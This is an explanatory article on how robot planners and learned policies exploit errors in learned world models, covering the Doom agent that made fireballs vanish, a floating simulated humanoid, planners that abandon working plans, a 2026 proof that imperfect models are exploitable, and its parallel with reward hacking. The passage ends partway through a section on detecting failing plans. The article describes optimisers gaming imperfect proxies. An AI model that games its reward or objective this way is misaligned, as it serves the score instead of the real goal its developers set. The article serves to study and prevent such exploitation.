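# How robot planners and policies exploit errors in learned world models

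## How robots use world models, and what it means to exploit one

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states from the current ones and a sequence of actions. In robotics, the observations are camera images and the actions are movement commands. A robot, or the engineers who train it, can use the model to try out actions without carrying them out. This is useful because trials on real hardware are slow and expensive, and someone has to reset the scene after each one. However, the predictions are never perfect, and an algorithm that searches for the actions with the best predicted outcome tends to find actions for which the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this model exploitation.

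### Inputs, outputs and two kinds of model

A world model takes a description of the present and an action as input. The description consists of one or more camera images, sometimes with the positions of the robot's joints. The action is usually a short list of numbers that gives the movement of the joints or the gripper. The model's output describes the next moment. To predict further ahead, the program feeds that output back in as if it were a new observation, together with the next action, and repeats. The resulting sequence of actions and predicted states is called an imagined rollout, whereas a real rollout records what happened when a robot acted. Many world models also include a component that scores each predicted state, for instance by its distance from an image of the goal.

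*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, a survey by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes world models from other components by their function. An object detector is not a world model because it describes only the present. A policy, which chooses the robot's next action from what it observes, is a world model only if it also predicts outcomes. An inverse model works in the opposite direction from a world model, estimating the action that leads from a present state to a desired one.

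A video world model predicts future camera images. Most current ones are diffusion models, networks that start from random noise and remove it in steps until a clip remains, guided by the current image and the robot's actions. They usually work in a compressed space and decode the result into pixels at the end. A latent world model skips the decoding. An encoder turns each image into numerical features, and a predictor computes the features that the next image should have. DINO-WM, a latent model used in several of the planning experiments, takes its features from an existing image encoder, DINOv2.

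A person can watch a generated video, and a policy that already takes images as input can use it directly. But a video model uses much of its capacity on texture, lighting and background, while the success of a grasp may depend on a small detail of contact, so a video can look convincing and still get that detail wrong. Latent predictions take far less computation, but a person can't look at a list of features and see that a cup has passed through a table.

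### Four uses

The most direct way for a robot to use a world model is to plan with it at the moment of acting. A planner searches over action sequences for the one with the best predicted outcome. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a widely used planner, samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples again around them and repeats. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran CEM for 30 iterations, sampling 300 sequences in each and keeping the best 30. The world model therefore predicted 9,000 outcomes for each 25-action plan.

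That number partly explains why planners that search heavily tend to use latent models. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) timed four video models, and the fastest produced 23 frames a second. At that rate, generating 9,000 clips of 25 frames one after another would take more than two and a half hours. Robots with a video model can instead use a policy to propose a handful of actions and the model to rank them, which takes less computation. In either case, the robot often executes only part of the plan, observes the result and plans again, which is called replanning or model predictive control.

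Developers also use world models to train policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers mostly train these policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, which limits them to what the recordings cover. Reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success, can go beyond the recordings, but it needs a very large number of attempts. The world model simulates these attempts. The policy chooses actions, the model generates the next images, a separate network evaluates whether the simulated episode succeeded, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. The world model can also generate new demonstration videos. An inverse model then infers the actions in them, and the policy learns by imitating these demonstrations.

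A third use is to score a policy before its release. On hardware, every trial needs a person to reset the scene, watch and record the result. In *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe running the policy inside a video model instead, starting from a set of images, then scoring each imagined episode and averaging the scores into a success rate. The predicted rates do not always match the real ones, though Mei and colleagues consider them valuable for ranking policies. This procedure does not optimise against the model directly, but a team that tests many policies and keeps the one with the best score does so indirectly.

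Finally, a world action model predicts future video and robot actions together in a single network. In its basic form, it generates the next stretch of both, and the robot carries out the actions without a search over alternatives. Learning to predict video teaches the network how objects move, which shapes the actions it produces. Wang and colleagues report analyses suggesting that this effect on learning may account for as much of the benefit as predicting the future at run time. Without a search, nothing at run time selects for the model's mistakes, but the network can still make them. For example, it can predict a firm grasp alongside a movement that misses the object. Adding a search, which these architectures permit, brings the selection back.

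One world model may serve several of these purposes at once. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) call such a model a centralised point of failure for this reason. Robotics laboratories are now scaling these models up for real-world use.

### Hallucination

Jiang and colleagues define hallucination as a systematic mismatch between the outcome a world model predicts and the real outcome of the same actions. In their opening example, the model generates a successful grasp, but the real gripper fails when given the same commands. Random noise would largely average out over many rollouts, but a systematic mismatch recurs whenever the policy takes the same actions, so training can make the policy depend on it.

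Hallucinations can also look normal. Mei and colleagues cite tests in which video models show a drink pouring into a cup while the amount of liquid in the cup stays the same. Larger models tend to produce smoother, better-looking video, but they still break physical laws.

Jiang and colleagues trace the growth of such errors to two sources. One is the loop in which the model conditions on its own output. Suppose that each prediction adds a small new error ε, and that the model multiplies whatever error is already present by a factor *a*. After *H* steps the total is

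ε (1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^(*H*−1)).

After fifty steps, the error is 50ε if *a* is 1 and about 1,164ε if *a* is 1.1. So a model that predicts the next frame almost correctly can be useless for predicting the fiftieth. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for models with linear dynamics, in which powers of a matrix replace powers of *a*.

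Jiang and colleagues also measured this growth by having four video models generate rollouts of 128, 256 and 512 frames and comparing them with recordings. LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, rose with length for every model. For the best one, it rose from 0.047 at 128 frames to 0.091 at 512. But FVD, which compares the statistics of whole sets of videos, was lower (better) at 512 frames than at 128 for the other three models. A set of clips can apparently become more typical of real video while its individual frames move further from what really happened.

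The other source is drift away from the training data. A world model learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, such as demonstrations by people or the attempts of an untrained policy. As training changes the policy, its actions become less like those in the recordings, and the model has to predict out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike its training data. The same problem can arise with a planner, even without training, because the action sequences it samples can lead to states that no recording contains. The recordings may also include too few failures. Mei and colleagues note that developers add failed attempts to the training data so that the model does not become biased towards always predicting success, a bias called optimism.

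### Why optimisation makes ordinary error worse

Any forecaster might have the defects described so far. They become dangerous when something selects among the forecasts, and a small invented example shows how much difference this selection makes.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 candidate plans, of which 20 would succeed on the real robot. The world model correctly predicts success for 19 of those 20, but it also predicts success for 2% of the 980 plans that would fail, which is about 20 plans. About half of the 39 or so plans it predicts will succeed would therefore fail. The model is still excellent by the usual standard, since its predictions are correct for roughly 979 of the 1,000 plans. But failing plans outnumber successful ones by 49 to one, so even a low error rate on the failing plans produces about as many false predictions of success as there are good plans. On a harder task,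 where only 5 plans in 1,000 would succeed, the same error rates would make about four out of five predictions of success false.

The planner chooses the approved plan with the best score, which adds a further bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value should be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the chosen option is usually one whose value was overestimated. Comparing more options increases this overestimate, even when the estimates are just as accurate. If all options are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the best-looking of 10 options will on average appear about 1.5 units better than it is, the best of 100 about 2.5 units, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

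This is an old problem outside robotics, and *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through auctions and managerial decisions. The problem can arise even without noisy estimates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which someone chooses a treatment level between 0 and 1 using a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data. If the best level is 0.9, optimising with the model selects 1.0, where the predicted outcome is 95% of the best attainable. That level lies away from the data, and the real outcome there is zero.

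For planners, You and colleagues put a bound on the damage. Write *D*(*u*) for the true cost of a plan *u*, meaning how far from the goal it ends, and *D̂*(*u*) for the cost that the model predicts. The planner executes *û*, the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while *u*\* is the plan with the lowest true cost. If no prediction among the candidates is off by more than *g*, then

*D*(*û*) ≤ *D̂*(*û*) + *g* ≤ *D̂*(*u*\*) + *g* ≤ *D*(*u*\*) + 2*g*.

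The middle step holds because the planner preferred *û* to *u*\*. The executed plan is therefore worse than the best one by at most 2*g*. This bound is weak if *g* is large. *g* is the largest error over all the candidates, whereas developers normally monitor the average error on recorded data. A model with no error on recorded states can have an arbitrarily large error elsewhere. In planning experiments by You and colleagues, models trained from different random seeds had a spread of fourteen percentage points in success, which the error on held-out data did not account for.

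The direction of the error also matters. You et al. call a candidate plan a "hole" if its predicted cost is low and its true cost is high, and they argue that only such underestimates do harm. This is slightly too strong, because their own inequality includes the model's error on the truly best plan. If the model overestimates that plan's cost, the planner can pass it over and choose a worse one. Holes, however, are what cause a robot to fail at a plan that the model confidently predicted would succeed. If the model never underestimates cost, the chosen plan always turns out at least as well as predicted.

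Tian and colleagues make the same point about CEM. Some of the sequences kept at each iteration do lead to the goal, but others are kept only because the model underestimates their cost, and every further iteration gives these another chance to displace the good plans. Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

Training a policy inside the model applies this pressure repeatedly, because each update shifts the policy towards whatever scored well in the last batch of imagined rollouts. Wang and colleagues therefore rate exploitation as a more severe risk than ordinary prediction error.

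Model exploitation is optimisation that favours actions because the model is wrong about them, so they score well in the model and badly in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this in terms of two policies whose ranking in the model is the reverse of their ranking in reality. The robot's own optimiser causes exploitation, whereas in the attacks that Rathbun and colleagues study, an outsider subtly alters the camera images to corrupt the model's predictions.

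### An early case: Doom

In a clear demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom where monsters across a room shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. Another, with about 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The two networks together formed a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then tuned a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in this imitation. The controller did not play the real game until the final test.

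In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all during some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, certain movements made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller had access to the predictor's internal state as well as its output, much as if a player could read the game engine's memory, and that this made flaws easier to find. A policy that receives only generated images lacks that access.

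To fix this, they made the imitation less predictable. The predictor outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws from it are. The predictor is almost deterministic at low temperature. Raising the temperature makes fireballs move more erratically, and the player may die for no visible reason. The table gives the mean score and its spread after training at each temperature.

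| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the agent scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better than random play in the game. At so low a temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no flaw to discover and nothing to learn. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the model did contain the danger and the agent found movements through optimisation that removed it.

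Raising the temperature helped because a trick that depends on one exact response from the model stops working when the response varies. The gain is real but noisy, since the best average, 1,092, has a spread of 556. Too much randomness also hurts, and the average dropped at a temperature of 1.30.

The score inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so anyone who relied on it would have chosen 0.10, the worst of the five settings in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber identified 1.15 as the best setting by playing 100 episodes of the real game at each one, which is easy with Doom but much harder with a robot arm.

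## The 2026 proof that imperfect world models can be exploited

The Doom agent exploited flaws in one small model, and a better model might not have had them. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, first released in May 2026, Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and four co-authors studied how good a model must be, in general, to make exploitation impossible. They proved that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, a model can be exploited unless it ranks all the policies in their true order. They also worked out how far ahead a planner can look before a reversed ranking could cause a loss greater than a chosen amount.

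### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The proof describes the robot's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. A world model has the same states, actions and rewards but its own transition probabilities. The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

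Write *J*(*A*) for the real value of a policy *A* and *Ĵ*(*A*) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, *A* and *B*, such that

*Ĵ*(*A*) > *Ĵ*(*B*) and *J*(*A*) < *J*(*B*).

The definition concerns how a model ranks policies, not how accurately it estimates their values. A planner could safely use a model that halved the value of every policy, because the best policy would still rank first. But a model whose values are all within 1% of the truth can still reverse the order of two policies whose real values differ by 0.5%.

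Two kinds of model are not exploitable under the paper's definition. A trivial model gives every policy the same value. An equivalent model ranks all the policies in the set in the same order as their true values, even if its predictions are wrong. One example in the paper mixes the true transition probabilities with uniform random ones in a ratio of 70 to 30. This model still ranks policies correctly within a simple family that has a single adjustable probability.

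### Why some pair must be reversed

The main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region. A policy that chooses its actions at random is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. A region is open if every small enough change to the probabilities of any policy in it gives another policy in the region. If the policies in such a set differ in real value, a model that is neither trivial nor equivalent must rank at least one pair of them in the wrong order.

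An invented example shows why. A robot handles full and empty boxes, and grips each one either hard or softly. Its policy is two numbers: *p*, the probability of gripping a full box hard, and *q*, the same for an empty box. Suppose that near the current policy, value in the model rises by 3 for each unit of *p* and by 1 for each unit of *q*, while in reality the rates are 1 and 3. Gripping hard more often helps with both kinds of box in the model and in reality, but the model is wrong about which kind matters more. Raising *p* by 0.05 and lowering *q* by 0.05 therefore increases the policy's value by 0.10 in the model but decreases it by 0.10 in reality.

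The general argument works the same way. Value is a smooth function of the probabilities, so at each policy it has a gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If the gradients of *Ĵ* and *J* point in different directions at even one policy in the region, some small step from that policy raises one value and lowers the other. The policies before and after the step form a reversed pair.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out the remaining case, in which the two gradients point the same way throughout the region. For a finite number of states and actions, value is a ratio of polynomials in the probabilities. If the gradients of two such functions line up throughout one small region, they line up for all policies that give every action some chance. Any path along which *Ĵ* stays constant then keeps *J* constant too, so the real value depends only on the value in the model and rises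 with it. The model would then rank all policies correctly, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

The theorem holds even for the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin, and for the set of policies that take their most likely action 99.9% of the time in every state, because both sets contain open regions. The reversals therefore aren't limited to poor or erratic policies that no training method would produce. If only policies that score almost perfectly in the model are considered, their scores in the model differ by less than the margin, but this doesn't limit the difference in their real performance in the same way.

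### The parallel with reward hacking

The definition adapts an earlier one for rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares the true reward function with the proxy that the designer actually uses, in the same world. The pair is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a worse result never scores higher than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

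Skalse and colleagues proved that hackability is just as hard to avoid, and one of their arguments applies unchanged to world models. Suppose policies may toss a weighted coin at the start of an episode and follow either the best policy or the worst one until the end. (If the best and worst policies are not the same in the model as in reality, there is already a reversal.) Suppose also that some other policy is worth as much in the model as a toss with a 60% chance of picking the best policy, but only as much as a toss with a 40% chance in reality. This policy then ranks above an even toss in the model and below it in reality. Such a reversal can be avoided only if the two percentages match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

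Most robot policies choose each action from the current observation alone, so they can't remember the result of an earlier coin toss. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues used the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Their argument works for changes to the reward, which affect only the weights. It fails when the transition probabilities change, because the same policy then takes those actions at different frequencies in the model and in reality. The proof from gradients avoids this problem and gives their result as a special case.

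The parallel with reward hacking fails for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that for almost any finite set, and any true reward, there is a proxy reward that ranks the policies differently without strictly reversing any pair. It might treat two policies as equal where the true reward prefers one. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this theorem to rule out some degenerate sets.) This guarantee does not extend to world models. A counterexample amounts to a robot that sorts two kinds of parcel into two bins and earns a point for each correct choice. One policy is always right, another is always wrong, and the third puts everything into the same bin. These three policies keep the same order whatever a model predicts about which parcel comes next, so no model can rank them differently but harmlessly.

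In that case the guarantee fails harmlessly, because no model can get the ranking wrong. But the paper offers no simple test of when a model is safe on a finite set, and its authors doubt that one exists. A team that uses a world model to compare ten finished policies may therefore rank all ten correctly, but it can't tell beforehand from this theory whether it will.

### The safe horizon

Many reversals would be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a model as ε-exploitable if it prefers *A* to *B* by more than ε while reality prefers *B* to *A* by more than ε. Here ε is a tolerance that the designer chooses, and one unit is the largest reward the robot can earn in a single step. A reversal of this size is impossible if the planner's horizon is no longer than

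*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The horizon in this formula is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The remaining symbol, δ, is the model's largest single-step error over all states and actions. The error for each state and action is the total variation distance between the predicted and real probabilities of the next states, which measures how much probability the model puts on the wrong states. It is 0 when the prediction is perfect and 1 when the predicted and real distributions don't overlap.

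With ε = 1, the formula reduces to *H* = 1 + 1/√δ. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, δ is 0.01 and the safe horizon is 11 steps. If it misplaces at most 0.01%, the safe horizon is 101 steps, so reducing the maximum error a hundredfold makes the horizon only about nine times as long.

The derivation is short. Let *h* be the horizon and *B* the most by which the model can misjudge the value of any policy. A reversal by more than ε in both directions requires two misjudgements that add up to more than 2ε, so it can't happen if *B* is at most ε. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, had already found the exact value of *B*:

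*B* = *h*(*h* − 1)δ / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the safe horizon.

No better general formula exists, because one simple case reaches the limit. In that case, a robot earns 1 for every step on which it holds a cup and nothing after dropping it. One grip never slips, and the other has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. The model swaps the two grips. Each prediction is off by only one percentage point, but over 100 steps the secure grip earns 100 and the other earns about 63 on average. A planner that trusts the model picks the wrong grip and loses about 37% of the reward.

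Even within the safe horizon, a planner can lose more than ε. The definition counts a reversal only if both preferences exceed ε, but a planner takes the top-scoring policy however narrow its lead. If the model scores the wrong policy slightly higher, the real loss can approach 2*B*, which can be as large as 2ε. The bound for planners by You and colleagues has the same factor of two.

Theorists have known for over twenty years that small errors build up in this way. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved the first "simulation lemma" to determine how often a learning program has to try each action in a state before its model there is accurate enough to use. Their lemma is useless for anything as varied as camera images, because the error it permits in each transition probability shrinks with the square of the number of states. Later versions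 don't depend on the number of states and bound the misjudgement by *h*(*h* − 1)δ, which grows with the square of the horizon.

Lobel and Parr's bound is the older one divided by 1 + (*h* − 1)δ. The older proofs assumed that the model could misplace a new share δ of the probability at every step, which for δ = 0.01 adds up to all of it after 100 steps. But the same probability can't be misplaced twice, and Lobel and Parr showed that the predicted and real distributions must still overlap by at least (1 − δ)^*t* after *t* steps, which is 37% in this example. The correction matters when errors are large. At *h* = 100 and δ = 0.05, the older bound is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100, while the exact bound is 83. For a tolerance of 1, though, the older bound gives safe horizons of 10.5 steps at δ = 0.01 and 100.5 at δ = 0.0001, and the exact bound gives 11 and 101, so the improvement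 hardly changes the practical conclusion.

The choice of reward has a much larger effect. The formula allows for a reward on every step, but robotics teams usually score an attempt as a success or a failure. With that kind of score, Lobel and Parr's overlap argument implies that the model's predicted success rate can be off by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^*T* over *T* steps. To keep this error below ten percentage points, a robot can plan 10 steps ahead with δ = 0.01 and 1,053 steps with δ = 0.0001. The horizon now grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ. The standard is still demanding, because a δ of about 0.0002 would be needed for a 512-frame rollout, the longest on which Jiang and colleagues tested their video models.

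### How far the result reaches

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner or a training algorithm will find it. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own theorem, writing that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example with the boxes, an optimiser that follows the model's gradient would raise *p* three times as fast as *q*, for instance by 0.06 and 0.02. This adds 0.20 to the value in the model and 0.12 to the real value, so optimising in the model still helps even though the model is exploitable at that point.

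*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains when optimising a proxy reward becomes harmful. Training on the proxy can improve the true reward until the policy reaches the limit of what any policy can do and training has to change direction. If the angle between the two rewards is large enough, the new direction makes the true reward worse. This needn't happen in every task, but it becomes more likely with more optimisation. In Tian and colleagues' planning experiments with world models, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost also varied widely, from 0% to 68%.

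The theorem also does not imply that reversals are large. The paper compares its bound with four small models, each with three states and two actions, at a horizon of 10, so the largest possible value is 10.

| Model compared with reality | Worst one-step error δ | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Equivalent | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
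| Exploitable, first example | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable, second example | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The bound exceeds the actual reversal in every row. The model with the largest one-step error has a much smaller reversal than the one below it, so although a lower δ guarantees a longer safe horizon, the model with the lower δ isn't necessarily the safer one. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found a similar mismatch in a reproduction of LeWorldModel, a latent world model, on a navigation task. Of three trained versions, the one with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst for planning towards distant goals. Three versions are too few to establish the cause, especially as they differed in how many past frames they used.

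A definition closer to practice would compare the trained policy with the one that training started from. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) does this for rewards, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy gives it a lower true reward than a base policy. For a robot, the base could be a policy trained on demonstrations, and a developer would want to know whether further training inside the world model made it worse. The ranking definition doesn't show this, because it counts any reversed pair of policies, including policies that training would never reach.

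*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a follow-up by three of the proof's five authors, calls exploitation essentially unavoidable but argues that in practice it concentrates where the model is uncertain. MOPO and MOReL, which penalise or block uncertain predictions, rest on the same assumption. *RENEW* uses it to repair the model. An algorithm generates pairs of imagined rollouts from uncertain states, and a human judge picks the more physically realistic one of each pair. In tests on 10-by-10 mazes, a program that knew the true maze stood in for the human judge. After 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen at random. The repaired models have fewer errors to exploit, but they are still imperfect, so the theorem still applies.

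The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, which makes it hard to apply to a real robot. Its open region lies in the space of all policies, where every action in every state has a separate probability. There are far more possible camera images than weights in any neural network, so the policies a network can represent don't fill such a region, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The first half of the argument still applies. If the gradients of the two values with respect to the network's weights point in different directions at even one setting of the weights, a small change to the weights will raise one value and lower the other. A real model would avoid this only if the gradients pointed in the same direction at every setting, and there's no reason to expect that.

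The safe horizon is harder to defend because it depends on total variation distance. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) pointed out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this measure ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If a model predicts with certainty that a cup will stop one millimetre from where it really stops, the predicted and real outcomes don't overlap, so δ is 1, just as it would be if the prediction were a metre off. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps for a tolerance of 1.

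Asadi and colleagues instead measure error by distance. Their bound on the error after several steps is the sum given earlier for compounding errors, except that the growth factor, *K*, is the smaller of the factors by which the model and reality can magnify a small difference. The bound suits smooth motion well but contact less well, because a difference of a millimetre can determine whether a gripper holds an object or knocks it over. Both factors are then large if the model captures this effect, so *K* is large too.

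Even in a finite world, δ would be hard to measure. It is the maximum error over every state and action, including those that no recording contains. Estimating the error for just one state and action means repeating that action from that state many times. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2022, gives a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the maximum with the average error on the training data, which developers can measure. But this bound has a second term, which grows as training moves the policy away from the one that collected the data.

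## Planners that get worse the longer they search

Experiments on simulated robots and machines show that planners encounter the reversed rankings that the theorem proves exist, and that a longer search can make this more likely. In November 2026, Tian and colleagues reported that a standard planner had found a working plan for 122 of 148 navigation problems at some point in its search. By the end, it had replaced 64 of these plans with ones that failed.

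### A chemical reactor and a humanoid

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) used a planner to control a simulated chemical reactor. Three valves control the reactor's two feeds and an outlet, and ten instruments measure flows, pressure and composition. The planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals, the level at which the plant shuts down. Its world model was a neural network trained to predict the next measurements, using data from about half a million time steps of operation under conventional controllers.

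The plan covered 30 hours in 300 time steps, for a total of 900 valve settings. The planner started from the settings that the conventional controllers would have chosen and adjusted them 10,000 times by following the gradient of the predicted outcome. The finished plan moved the valves abruptly. When the simulator ran it, the measurements differed widely from the prediction and the pressure exceeded its limit. The system was simple and the training data were plentiful, so neither complexity nor a lack of data explains the failure.

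As a remedy, Boney and colleagues trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove artificial noise from short stretches of recorded operation. This network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so the squared size of the change can be used to penalize unfamiliar plans. With the penalty, the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than under the conventional controllers, and its behavior stayed close to what the model predicted.

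Boney and colleagues argued that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In a test with a simulated two-legged runner, they compared a planner that follows gradients with CEM, which only samples plans and selects among them. Without the penalty, the gradient planner failed completely, even though an ensemble of networks made the predictions. CEM still worked without the penalty, with an average score of 10,955, compared with 12,967 when the penalty was added. The scores had a spread of about 3,000, so this improvement is uncertain.

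CEM can still exploit model errors, though. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever et al., 2021) used a version of it to control five simulated bodies, and compared planning with learned models to planning with the simulator itself. When a humanoid was supposed to stand up, the planner found actions that the learned model predicted would make the body float in mid-air. In a task where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions between ball and cup correctly for ordinary action sequences, but the search found a sequence for which it predicted no collision.

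The planner rarely predicted more reward than it received when it used the true simulator. With a learned model it often did, and for the humanoid it did at nearly every time step. Training the models to predict further ahead kept lowering their average error on recorded data, the usual measure of accuracy, but beyond a certain length the planner earned less reward on two of the tasks. An ensemble of networks doubled the reward on the cup task, but Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation of model errors.

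### Executing the plan after every iteration

The floating humanoid is one case of a planner exploiting its model. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens and when in the search it begins. Their main example is Wall, a task in which an agent must go through a door to reach a goal in another room. A plan consists of 25 two-dimensional movements, or 50 numbers.

CEM first draws 300 plans from a broad normal distribution over these numbers. The world model predicts the image features at the end of each plan, and the plan's predicted cost is the distance between these features and those of a goal image. CEM then fits a new, usually narrower distribution to the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost and draws the next 300 from it. After 30 iterations, CEM returns the mean of the last distribution as the final plan.

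A robot normally executes only that final plan. Tian and colleagues executed the mean after every iteration, each time from the original starting position, and recorded its true cost, which is the same distance to the goal but computed from the image the simulator actually produced. With DINO-WM as the world model, the success rate on Wall rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when they let the search run for 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, but the true cost rose after iteration 11.

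Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of problems that a planner solves at some iteration but fails with its final plan. On Wall, the rate is 52% (64 of 122). They could compare the predicted costs of the working plan and the later failing plan in 61 of these 64 cases, and the failing plan had the lower cost every time. CEM was therefore working as intended, and the error lay in the predicted costs it received.

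The same test covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Besides DINO-WM, it used LeWM (LeWorldModel), which learns its own image features, and JEPA-WM, a third latent model. The second planner, MPPI, averages all the sampled plans, giving more weight to those with a lower predicted cost, instead of keeping only the best ones. The last two columns of the table give the success rate of the final plan, first without and then with the round-trip check, a repair described below.

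| World model | Task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Success alone | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
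| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

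(For MPPI, the adversarial rate refers to the mean plan and the success rates to a sampled one.)

Seven combinations, which include both planners and all three models, lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. The other six lost at most 8%. Four of the seven are on Wall, whose recordings contain an unusual error that may have affected those results. But CEM also lost 16% of its solved problems on Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, and 47% on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Those two tasks use other recordings.

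### Why the predictions look normal

An engineer could try to catch adversarial plans before the robot executes them by computing a score that should be higher for plans that will fail. The standard measure of how well such a score works is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A score that perfectly separates failing plans from successful ones has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5.

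Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration and tested how well several scores separated later plans that still worked from those that had turned adversarial. The predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Among novelty scores, which measure how much something differs from the training data, the distance from the predicted final state to its nearest neighbour in that data did slightly worse than chance, at 0.47 and 0.46. The best of the other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63.

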